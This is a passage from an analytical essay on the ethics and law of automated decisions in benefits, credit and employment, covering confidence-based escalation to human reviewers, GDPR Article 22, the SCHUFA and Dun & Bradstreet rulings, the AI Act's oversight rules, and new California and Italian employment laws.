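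The scale of automation adds to the danger. Employers who read CVs themselves make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one undervalues may impress another. If many welfare agencies use the same algorithm, they may all wrongly refuse the same people. Developers may then train the next system on data about the people who received benefits, which repeats the error.

The right would also shift the burden of proof. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence for which the judge had consulted a risk score calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualised sentence. The court answered in part that the tool's use of gender improved its accuracy, and that Loomis could have checked the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy across many defendants did not show that the score suited Loomis. Under their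 proposal, the decision-maker would have to justify the rule before using it, and the person could challenge the justification afterwards. The decision-maker could reply that a better procedure would take significant resources or do disproportionate harm to others, and the person could then propose an alternative that avoids both.

Machinists can accept nearly all of this, because Cen and Raghavan allow an algorithm to make the final decision if it takes proper account of uncertainty. They set a demanding standard for a better decision, and calibrated escalation fits it well. Automatic grants meet the standard easily, and even an automatic refusal can meet it if the evidence is certain enough and specific enough to the individual. However, human review on request can't replace the required care, because that care must come before the harm.

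### Reasons and contestation

A person who loses a benefit may want to know why, and to whom she can object. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. They want this right in addition to audits, impact assessments and other regulation of whole systems, which American proposals focused on at the time. An audit may improve later decisions, but it doesn't resolve the case of someone the system has already refused. Kaminski and Urban look for workable procedures in schemes that already handle large numbers of disputes, such as the American law on disputed credit-card charges.

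Supporters of automated decisions often point out that human reasoning is opaque too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison, because machines that decide on loans or benefits usually replace a bureaucracy, not one person's private judgment. Bureaucracies have rules about evidence, reasons and appeals. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who explains that institutions require reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error. Replacing officials with machines may remove these protections. An applicant can tell a loan officer that her credit file contains a mistake, but an online form may give her no way to report it. The decision may also seem to come from no one, which leaves nobody to answer for it.

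The chapter also draws on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who separate two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision may be arbitrary because officials apply a rule inconsistently, which automation can largely fix. It may also be arbitrary because the rule has no good reason behind it, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A machine can apply such a rule with perfect consistency and still make arbitrary decisions. Adding a confidence score doesn't help, because a score isn't a reason. The warehouse worker can't dispute "we refused your claim with 97% confidence", but she knows which fact to correct if she is told "we refused your claim because the tax records show two jobs".

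Cox doubts that the demand for reasons favours people over machines. Judges sometimes face normative uncertainty, meaning they don't know what they ought to do. Cox argues that a judge who responds rationally to this uncertainty will struggle to give the kind of explanation that humanists demand of a machine.

A machine may even be easier to test. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) observes that a lawyer can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. However, when an algorithm gives a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, someone can change one input and see whether the result changes, without the company revealing its code. The warehouse worker could ask the office to run her claim again without the old job to see whether the job had mattered. An official's judgment rarely allows such an exact test. But somebody still has to accept the worker's evidence that the job ended,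 and an applicant who objects to the rule itself needs someone with the authority to depart from it.

Human review on request suits this argument well, since a person can contest a decision only once it exists. The office must tell her about the decision and the reasons for it, and the reviewer must be able to reverse it, or the right may do little good. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that a carelessly designed right of appeal to a human could worsen both the unequal effects of machine decisions and the indignity of receiving one. Favourable decisions can need reasons too. When two households compete for one flat, the one refused may need to know why the other came first.

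### Role-reversibility and mercy

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, care more about who judges than about how accurately they judge. They argue that judgment in a democracy should be *role-reversible*, meaning that the judge could one day be in the position of the person judged. Such a judge can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the community can regard the judgment as a form of self-rule. Their central example is the criminal jury. A juror may later be a defendant, but a trial or sentence poses no threat to a machine, so by their test the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

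Better results would not defeat this argument, because it doesn't depend on results. *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) offers a more promising reply. Role-reversibility may be necessary when people judge each other, but it is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For example, human judges may be less cruel because they know they too could face the law, and a machine might not need that restraint.

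Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. If they are right, the reply fails for any decision in which mercy has a place.

Mercy is a particular problem for calibrated escalation because a confidence score estimates the chance that a decision is correct. Suppose an applicant misses a deadline by two days because her child is in hospital, and the rule has no exception. The machine may correctly refuse her with 99.9% confidence. If an official overlooked the delay out of mercy, a developer who scores decisions against the rule would count that as an error. Her case would never reach a person if the system escalated only low-confidence decisions, but it would if the system escalated all adverse ones.

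She could also ask for mercy afterwards by requesting human review. Role-reversibility is harder to satisfy this way, because an applicant who never asks is judged only by a machine. The principle applies to acquittals as well as convictions, so taken strictly it would rule out even the neighbour's automatic grant. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment only in certain spheres, and their argument is much stronger for a jury deciding guilt than for an official comparing two income figures.

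*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that a human should decide when a person's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty, are at stake. A machine's decision can then be an injustice even if human experts agree that it is right, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. Review afterwards would be a poor substitute. If a judge confirms a machine's detention order after a month, the judge can take responsibility for the detention from then on, but nobody took responsibility for the month the prisoner has already served.

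### Decisions that favour what can be counted

Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that automation changes a decision by shifting it towards data that a system can quantify and away from qualities that are hard to measure. Comparing human and machine error rates overlooks this change because it assumes that both are making the same decision. They compare the shift to the ranking of American law schools, which reduces very different institutions to a single order and favours whatever is easy to count. They add that decisions about people involve emotion and moral judgment, which algorithms are not ready to supply and may never be.

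A hypothetical housing office gives priority to families in the greatest need. Its officials used to judge need by talking to each family, but the office now uses a machine that considers income, rent and the number of children. As with the tools that rate teachers, a test based on the same three figures may find the machine 99% accurate without showing what the office lost when officials stopped talking to families.

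This objection applies to grants as well as refusals, because the standard has changed for everyone. Neither human review on request nor escalating more cases answers it if the reviewer applies the same figures. Even human review of every case may fail when the machine prepares the file. Solove and Matsumi warn that combining people and machines can draw attention to the automated parts of a decision and away from the moral ones, and they had yet to see a workable plan for doing it.

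The best reply is that the law had often settled what to count, for example with an income limit, long before machines made the decisions. Numbers can also protect applicants. Solove and Matsumi quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that algorithms can eliminate "noise", the unwanted variation in human judgments. This reply works well for the warehouse worker's income but badly for a decision about whether a parent can care for a child, where people disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. Cox argues that normative uncertainty also limits the Better Decision Argument. The parenting decision shows why, since nobody can count the errors until someone has settled what the right decisions are.

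### Whether a hurried signature is enough

An official who approves each result after twenty seconds hasn't looked for facts missing from the form or considered anything the machine's figures left out, so the applicant gets no individual justice. Cen and Raghavan accept cursory consideration only where the risk of harm is very low, which excludes decisions that could take away someone's housing benefit.

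A signature on the decision letter gives the applicant an official's name, which partly answers the complaint that automated decisions come from no one. But an official who never formed a view can only repeat the machine's reasons. To contest the decision, the applicant needs someone who can consider a new argument and change the result, and a signature doesn't provide that.

A hurried official who signs a housing benefit decision without reading the file still meets the formal condition of role-reversibility, since the official may one day claim the benefit too. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi's distinction between formal ideals and substantive ends, which supported the case for AI judges, also counts against relying on that signature. Without reading the file, the official can't imagine being in the applicant's place or find a reason for mercy. Similarly, the signature may make the official responsible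 on paper, but it is hard to see how anyone can own a decision they didn't make.

The arguments for a human decision don't always favour reviewing every case over escalating some of them. If officials spend twenty seconds on each of 100,000 files, nobody gets a considered judgment, whereas 20,000 people get one if the office escalates only the 20,000 doubtful files and spends thirty minutes on each. But the other 80,000 still include people whom the machine refuses with high confidence, and neither the argument from individual justice nor the one from role-reversibility gives them a weaker claim to a human decision as that confidence rises. If a tenth of those 80,000 decisions are refusals, reviewing each for thirty minutes would take 4,000 hours a year, on top of the 10,000 hours the office already spends on doubtful cases.

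## Whether data-protection and AI law allow decisions that no person reviews

In the EU, an office that wants its system to decide cases alone when it has high confidence must first account for Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The benefit office's automatic refusal of the warehouse worker at 97% confidence is such a decision, because no official opened her file and the letter ends her claim.

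### The prohibition and its exceptions

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats Article 22 as a default prohibition, according to Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 Jotwell review of a law-journal article. Under this reading, the worker does not have to object to be protected, although the word "right" suggests that she does. Without a valid exception, the office breaks the law by issuing the refusal, even if she never learns that a machine decided her claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted the same reading in 2023. For companies, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of global annual turnover, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy.

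The article does not apply when a decision's effects are too small. A survey of European case law by the Future of Privacy Forum, FPF (2022), describes the test for this as involving several factors and depending on the case. Refusing a benefit clearly has a large enough effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example.

In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions that allow an organisation to take a solely automated decision: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or EU or national law authorises it.

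Consent suits few high-stakes decisions, because people must be free to withhold it. Someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent can hardly reject a public authority's terms. A bank could ask for consent if its staff handled the applications of people who declined. But the number of applications staff handled would then depend on applicants' preferences as well as on the escalation threshold.

The contract exception covers a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. Guidelines that the EU's regulators finalised in 2018 give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without sifting them automatically. The guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. Calibrated escalation can make necessity harder to show,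 because a bank that sends a fifth of its loan applications to staff has shown that staff can decide them. The bank can reply that its staff could not handle the other four-fifths in time, but a regulator may regard that as a choice about staffing.

The benefit office has no contract with the applicant, so in practice it needs a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the people concerned, as German tax and social-benefit law does. The legislature therefore has to decide whether the office may refuse claims automatically.

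When an organisation relies on the consent or contract exception, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, as Legiscope's *GDPR Article 22* explains. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. A bank that can use an exception may therefore decide without involving a person beforehand, but must provide human review on request.

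Solely automated decisions face a further restriction when they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. They require either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the organisation must also protect the person's rights. A system that decides disability benefits from medical records must meet these requirements even when its confidence score is high.

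### The proposed change to the contract exception

The contract exception may become easier to use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

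EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. The EU's privacy regulators asked for clarification so that the Digital Omnibus changes would be meaningful and legally sound, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing article. Their first draft appeared to drop the restructuring, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. In April 2026 the Council's presidency brought back a milder amendment. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition and all three exceptions. The change to the contract exception is in recital 38, part of the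 preamble that guides interpretation. Under that recital, an organisation need not show that only a machine could have taken the decision. A presidency note from June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no further changes to the amendment or the recital.

EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a final text.

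The wording in the April and June drafts would help a bank that uses calibrated escalation, because having human reviewers would no longer suggest that automation was unnecessary. The bank would still have to explain why the contract required an automated decision. The wording would not help the benefit office, which would still need an authorising law.

### People the reviewers never reach

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that human input may be adequate for a system in general while some groups of people receive fully automated decisions. They call this selective automation, and calibrated escalation is designed to work this way. Selective automation weakens an office's argument that its decisions aren't solely automated because officials examine the difficult ones carefully.

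The hypothetical office with 100,000 cases can truthfully report 10,000 hours of careful review a year, but it spent none of those hours on the 80,000 people whose cases were decided automatically. Article 22 protects each person from a solely automated decision, so the office cannot defend itself against the warehouse worker's complaint by pointing to its careful review of other people's files. Raising the threshold would give more people a reviewer but would not change the legal position of those still above it.

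Auditing a sample of decisions afterwards doesn't solve the problem either. If an official pulls the worker's file a month later and finds the mistake, the office can correct it, but the refusal was solely automated when it took effect. If choosing the threshold and testing the model counted as human involvement, Article 22 would prohibit nothing, because, as Huq observed, people design every such system.

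Automatic grants are harder to classify. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to "legal effects" without requiring them to be adverse, and a grant changes someone's legal position as much as a refusal does. The EU's parallel directive for police and criminal justice refers to an "adverse" legal effect, which suggests that the GDPR's broader wording was deliberate. However, a prohibition meant to protect people has little purpose when they receive everything they asked for. German law expressly allows solely automated insurance decisions that grant the customer's request.

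Binns and Veale raise a related problem, which Hildebrandt describes as whether the prohibition concerns potential effects or only realised ones. Suppose a machine that can both grant and refuse applications grants the neighbour's. If potential effects count, it matters that the neighbour could have received an automated refusal. No applicant runs that risk if the machine can only grant claims and must leave all others to officials. An office that wants to automate favourable decisions is therefore legally safer if its system cannot refuse claims.

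The officials who receive the remaining files still know that the system did not approve them. Binns and Veale warn that automated steps early in a process can influence the person who makes the final decision. Hildebrandt gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. The estimate can influence human decisions on insurance, housing or credit, yet Article 22 may not apply because a person takes the last step.

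### SCHUFA and the score that decides who gets a person

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice considered an automated step that comes before the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on OQ and for its reasoning. SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but withheld the weight it gave each factor, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

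The Court applied the three conditions in Article 22: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract.

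The Court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. OQ could have demanded an explanation from the lender, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it, because it would not have taken a decision.

When the system automatically refuses the warehouse worker's claim at 97% confidence, the refusal is a solely automated decision regardless of the *SCHUFA* judgment. The judgment matters more for the earlier step, in which the confidence score determines whether an official looks at the file.

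There is a good argument that this sorting is also a decision. Suppose that everyone the machine would refuse with 97% confidence loses the claim, while a fifth of those it would refuse with 83% confidence win because an official telephones them. Being sent to an official then matters a great deal to a claimant, and the score alone determines who is sent. The Court's broad definition of a decision could cover this sorting, especially if one company supplies the score and another acts on it. Otherwise, a firm that sells confidence scores to benefit offices could say, as SCHUFA did, that its customers make the decisions.

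The opposing argument is that a confidence score describes how likely the machine is to be right, whereas SCHUFA's credit score described OQ's ability to pay. Sorting a file into a queue doesn't grant or refuse anything. If the machine refuses the claim, Article 22 already applies to the refusal, so within a single office there is no gap in protection of the kind that worried the Court. A rule that treated all sorting as a decision could also cover routine office work, such as sending self-employed people's applications to a specialist.

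The opposing argument is stronger when an official examines an escalated file afresh, because the applicant then gets a human decision and the sorting has done her little harm beyond a delay. The argument is much weaker when an office claims that officials decide every case but uses the score to determine how closely they review each one. If officials spend two minutes on each high-confidence refusal and nearly always approve it, the office draws strongly on the machine's output. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, that output may be the real decision even though an official approved it.

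A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that officials are approving a machine's decisions without reviewing them. If a calibrated machine refuses 100 claims at 97% confidence, an official who investigates each one perfectly will uphold about 97, while one who reads nothing will uphold all 100. Chance could hide that difference of three, though it would be less likely to hide the difference of 17 expected at 83% confidence. An office that wants to show its reviewers think for themselves therefore needs evidence of how they work, as well as how often they agree with the machine.

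### Evidence that a person was really involved

The regulators' 2018 guidelines require more than token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

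The EDPS's checklist of May 2026 is the most detailed list of what real human involvement could look like. It builds on the EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight, which examined common misconceptions. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, which have their own data-protection regulation, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance. A bank or national benefit office could meet every item and still break the law, but the items are useful evidence of what the regulator considers effective.

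Several items on the checklist concern reviewers' working conditions: a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and rotation between tasks so that approving results doesn't become a habit. Reviewers receive a plain-language summary of the system's reasoning in each case. Their job description expressly allows them to override the system, and they can halt it entirely without fear of reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. An official who has to approve 150 files before lunch lacks most of these protections, even if the job description allows overrides.

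To get evidence that approval rates can't provide, an office can periodically test how reviewers decide without the machine's help. It can also insert simulated errors, where this is safe, and record how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. If an office plants 20 wrong refusals among the files the machine was confident about and its officials approve 18, it learns more about their involvement than it would from a year of approval rates.

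The checklist supports escalation only in part. The EDPS recommends displaying confidence scores and having a formal way to escalate disagreements, including those between a person and a high-confidence system. Such a disagreement can arise only if someone looks at high-confidence results, and under calibrated escalation nobody does so before they take effect. The checklist also calls for more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on rights. Having two people review each refusal would use up the time that escalation is meant to save.

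The EDPS also warns that a system should not go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. This warning is better read as concerning a machine whose results people must keep correcting, though a critic could also apply it to one that sends 20,000 of its 100,000 cases to officials. The latter machine is working as intended if it correctly identifies the cases it can't decide and decides the others well.

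### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria requires by way of explanation

An applicant can use the right to contest a decision only if she knows what to dispute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile-phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how it had reached the result, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy.

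The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

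An adequate explanation for the warehouse worker might be "We counted income from two jobs. If we had counted only your income from the warehouse job, we would have granted the claim." A confidence score alone would not meet the Court's standard.

It is less clear whether the office must also explain why no official saw her file. The threshold is part of the procedure the office applied, and at 83% confidence an official might have reached a different result. Both points favour disclosing the threshold and her score. The office could answer that the Court required an explanation of the result, which depended on her recorded income, and that the threshold explains only who made the decision. Disclosing both would be safer and would place little burden on the office. If publishing the exact threshold helped fraudsters stay above it, the office could explain the rule in general terms.

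When a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it can't decide for itself what to withhold. It must submit the protected information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An office that buys its model from a supplier may owe applicants an explanation that only the supplier can give, so its contract should secure access to the necessary information.

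### Oversight of the system under the AI Act

Article 14(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 14(2)). Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider may build the measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

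Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

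None of these paragraphs requires anyone to review each output. The paragraph containing the words "in any particular situation" requires overseers to have the power to override an output, not to consider using it in every case. Supporters of per-case review could argue that nobody can override a refusal they have never seen, but where the Act requires people to confirm individual results, as with some biometric identifications, it does so in a separate rule. AllotNet's developers, who cite the Act as the basis for sending every rejection to a person, therefore go further than the general wording of Article 14 requires.

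Oversight must still be proportionate to the risk. A weekly log review might be enough for a system that sets the order of routine appointments. If a refusal could make a family lose its home within days, the overseers would need a chance to act sooner. The office could hold high-confidence refusals for 48 hours before sending them, while a monitoring team looks for unusual patterns. If refusals of people who had recently changed jobs suddenly tripled, the team could stop the batch and trace the increase to outdated tax records.

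That pause might satisfy the AI Act without changing the result under the GDPR. A team that sees a chart of 300 refusals has not considered the warehouse worker's circumstances, so her refusal remains solely automated. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, and according to the Act's preamble, classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other EU laws. An office that meets Article 14 of the AI Act therefore still needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

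The two laws also cover different systems. A simple program that refuses everyone above an income limit may fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. Hildebrandt, citing Binns and Veale, warns that AI legislation leaves a gap if it ignores such rule-based tools. Article 22 does apply to them, because it concerns automated processing of any kind.

EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council had approved a law amending the AI Act. SCL dates the law's adoption to 29 June 2026. The law postpones the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a benefit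 office that automates refusals must already comply with it.

### Laws that rely on notice, appeal or later review

Other recent laws give people ways to learn about automated decisions or challenge them, with less emphasis on prohibition.

| Law | What the person can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Learn about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it | In effect since 5 February 2026 |
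| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Obtain an explanation, express a view and ask a person to review the credit decision | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Receive notice beforehand and, with exceptions, opt out | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Rely on notice and later review | A court order limits enforcement |

The British Act fits calibrated escalation well because it generally lets an organisation leave a significant decision to a machine without needing a contract, consent or special law that permits it. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, so a lender that uses only financial records has more freedom to automate than an agency that decides disability benefits from medical files.

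The British safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. An applicant refused automatically at 97% confidence can therefore demand that a person reconsider, but an applicant whose file is escalated has no such right under these provisions if an official makes a meaningful but mistaken decision. That applicant must rely on whatever other appeals exist. An office could treat both applicants alike by offering them the same review.

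The rights in the Consumer Credit Directive apply whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee takes the final decision. A loan applicant can therefore request a human review whether or not the system escalated the application to an employee. The directive leaves Article 22 of the GDPR in place, so a lender must still have a valid exception before it automates a refusal.

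California's privacy rules give people a choice before the decision. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as housing, employment, lending and healthcare. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they meet much the same three conditions that define meaningful human involvement. For example, a landlord's software might approve or reject most prospective tenants and send doubtful applications to an employee. If the employee meets all three conditions, the rules treat the escalated applications as human decisions and the others as automated, much as Article 22 does.

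The landlord must notify applicants before using the software and generally let them opt out of it. A person handles the application of anyone who opts out, however confident the software would have been, so opting out becomes another trigger for escalation. The landlord need not offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. An appeal suits calibrated escalation better because only applicants who are unhappy with the result are likely to use it. But by the time an applicant wins an appeal, someone else may have moved into the flat.

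Colorado's SB 26-189 also relies on notice and later review. A court order limits its enforcement, so applicants there can't yet count on its protections. A company that operates in several places may find it simplest to offer human review on request everywhere, but in the EU that offer alone would not make an automated refusal lawful.

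## Decisions the law reserves for a person

Several laws newer than the GDPR require a person to make or confirm some decisions, such as dismissing an employee or refusing to pay for medical treatment, however accurate the machine is and however high its confidence score. Article 22 of the GDPR is less strict, because consent, a contract or an authorising law can lift its prohibition on significant decisions made solely by automated means.

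Suppose the warehouse worker's employer uses software that measures how fast its staff pick orders. After six slow weeks, the software recommends dismissing her, with 99% confidence. But her scanner had failed to record a third of the items she picked.

### Dismissal and discipline in California

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, will govern a dismissal like hers from 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill in 2025. It applies to private and public employers. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people.

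Under the Act, an employer must not rely *solely* on such a system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the software ended the warehouse worker's employment without anyone looking at her record, the employer would break the first rule. If a manager read the recommendation but had little other information, someone would have to check the recommendation against evidence under the second.

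That evidence can be the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. In the warehouse worker's case, a reviewer who looks only at the scanner data will see a slow picker, while one who talks to her supervisor may learn of a problem with the scanner. Crowell & Moring's *California's “No Robo Bosses Act” Is Now Law* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns employers that rubber-stamping a result will not satisfy the Act. However, an employer might still satisfy it by carefully checking only the scanner data.

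The employer may not use the output for the decision if it can't corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer can therefore block use of the output, although the Act doesn't specify the reviewer's rank or training. The employer can still dismiss the worker based on other evidence.

The Act does not define "primarily". If a manager gives equal weight to the software's score and each of two poor evaluations, the employer could argue that the score was only one of three factors, so nobody had to corroborate it. However, once a claimant has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the Act requires the employer to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. An employer with no record of its reasons would find that difficult.

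A drafting slip may weaken this provision. The bill once covered "deactivation" (closing a worker's account) as well as discipline and termination, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Legislators later removed deactivation, but the enacted clause on the burden of proof still begins with "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", so an employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift in dismissal cases. That reading is hard to defend because the end of the clause refers to termination, and a commentary in the National Law Review treats the clause as covering dismissals.

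Both tests depend on how heavily the employer relied on the output, not on how accurate the system is. An employer is likely to rely most on a system that is usually right, so a well-calibrated score of 99% makes the duty to involve a person more likely to apply. Under calibrated escalation, by contrast, the system would decide a case with that score without involving a person.

An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance and state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, so the review must happen before the employer sends the notice. The notice must also name a contact and explain that the employer may not retaliate. Employees can request a meaningful description of their data. A warehouse worker might then see that the software had counted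 400 items on a day when she picked 600.

The penalties are modest. California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors can sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees. If each dismissal counted as one violation, an employer that let software dismiss 100 people would owe $50,000 in civil penalties. An earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages themselves. According to a critical article in the National Law Review (2026), employees may still be able to sue for penalties on the state's behalf, but can't recover lost wages or compensation for distress under the Act. The Act also doesn't void a dismissal that violates it.

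The Act does not cover independent contractors. A union can waive it in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. The Act also exempts some aviation, space and defence work under federal rules or contracts. But it has no exemption for an individual employee who agrees to let the software decide.

In a statement published in MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argued that employers were adopting AI for productivity and savings with "no safeguards in place to prevent harm to workers". This concern about harm explains why the Act covers dismissals but not promotions.

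### Employment decisions in Italy

Italy's rule, Article 41 of Legislative Decree 179/2026, covers more decisions and has a stronger sanction. Since 23 October 2026, employers that use AI must not base a final decision to start, change or end an employment relationship solely on automated processing. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* explains that the rule covers disciplinary measures and performance assessments, and that a natural person with effective and autonomous powers must make the decision. The rule applies even if the employee consents.

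The article doesn't list the evidence this person must use. The government's explanatory report on the draft, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describes someone who can re-examine the basis of the algorithm's assessment and depart from it where necessary, giving adequate reasons. The report mentions reasons only for departing from the assessment, so an employer that followed it literally could create the problem DLA Piper described, in which disagreeing with a machine takes more work than agreeing.

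The employment lawyer Ettore Di Stefano, interviewed in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), says a signature alone will not be enough. The company must be able to show a real process behind the signature, with defined roles for the people who assess and decide. Employees can also ask for an explanation they can understand, given with a person's involvement. The explanation covers the decision, AI's part in it and the main factors considered.

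A decision that breaches the rule is void. The draft applied this only to dismissals, but the final text extends it to the employer's other decisions. Under Italian employment law, a void dismissal generally entitles the worker to reinstatement and back pay. An Italian employer that let software dismiss 100 people could therefore have to reinstate them all, which is a much stronger reason to review each case than a $500 fine.

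Article 41 covers favorable decisions as well as adverse ones, so it could hurt someone it is meant to protect. If software automatically promoted the warehouse worker to shift supervisor, the promotion would change her employment relationship and, on the article's wording, would also be void. The employer could fix this by having a manager properly consider the promotion, but until then she couldn't count on the new job.

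Article 41 changes existing law less than its wording suggests. The labour lawyer Emanuele Dagnino observes in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro* that the GDPR already prohibited most of these decisions. Employees could rarely give valid consent, so the article's main effect is to remove the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. Dagnino also sees the article as a safeguard against the EU's plans to simplify its digital laws, which could weaken the GDPR's protection.

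The largest gap affects job seekers. Finding and selecting candidates doesn't count as a final decision under Article 41, even when it excludes someone from the next stage. Software could reject 990 of 1,000 applicants without breaching the article if a person chose among the last ten. The GDPR would still apply to the 990 rejections, so the employer would need one of its exceptions.

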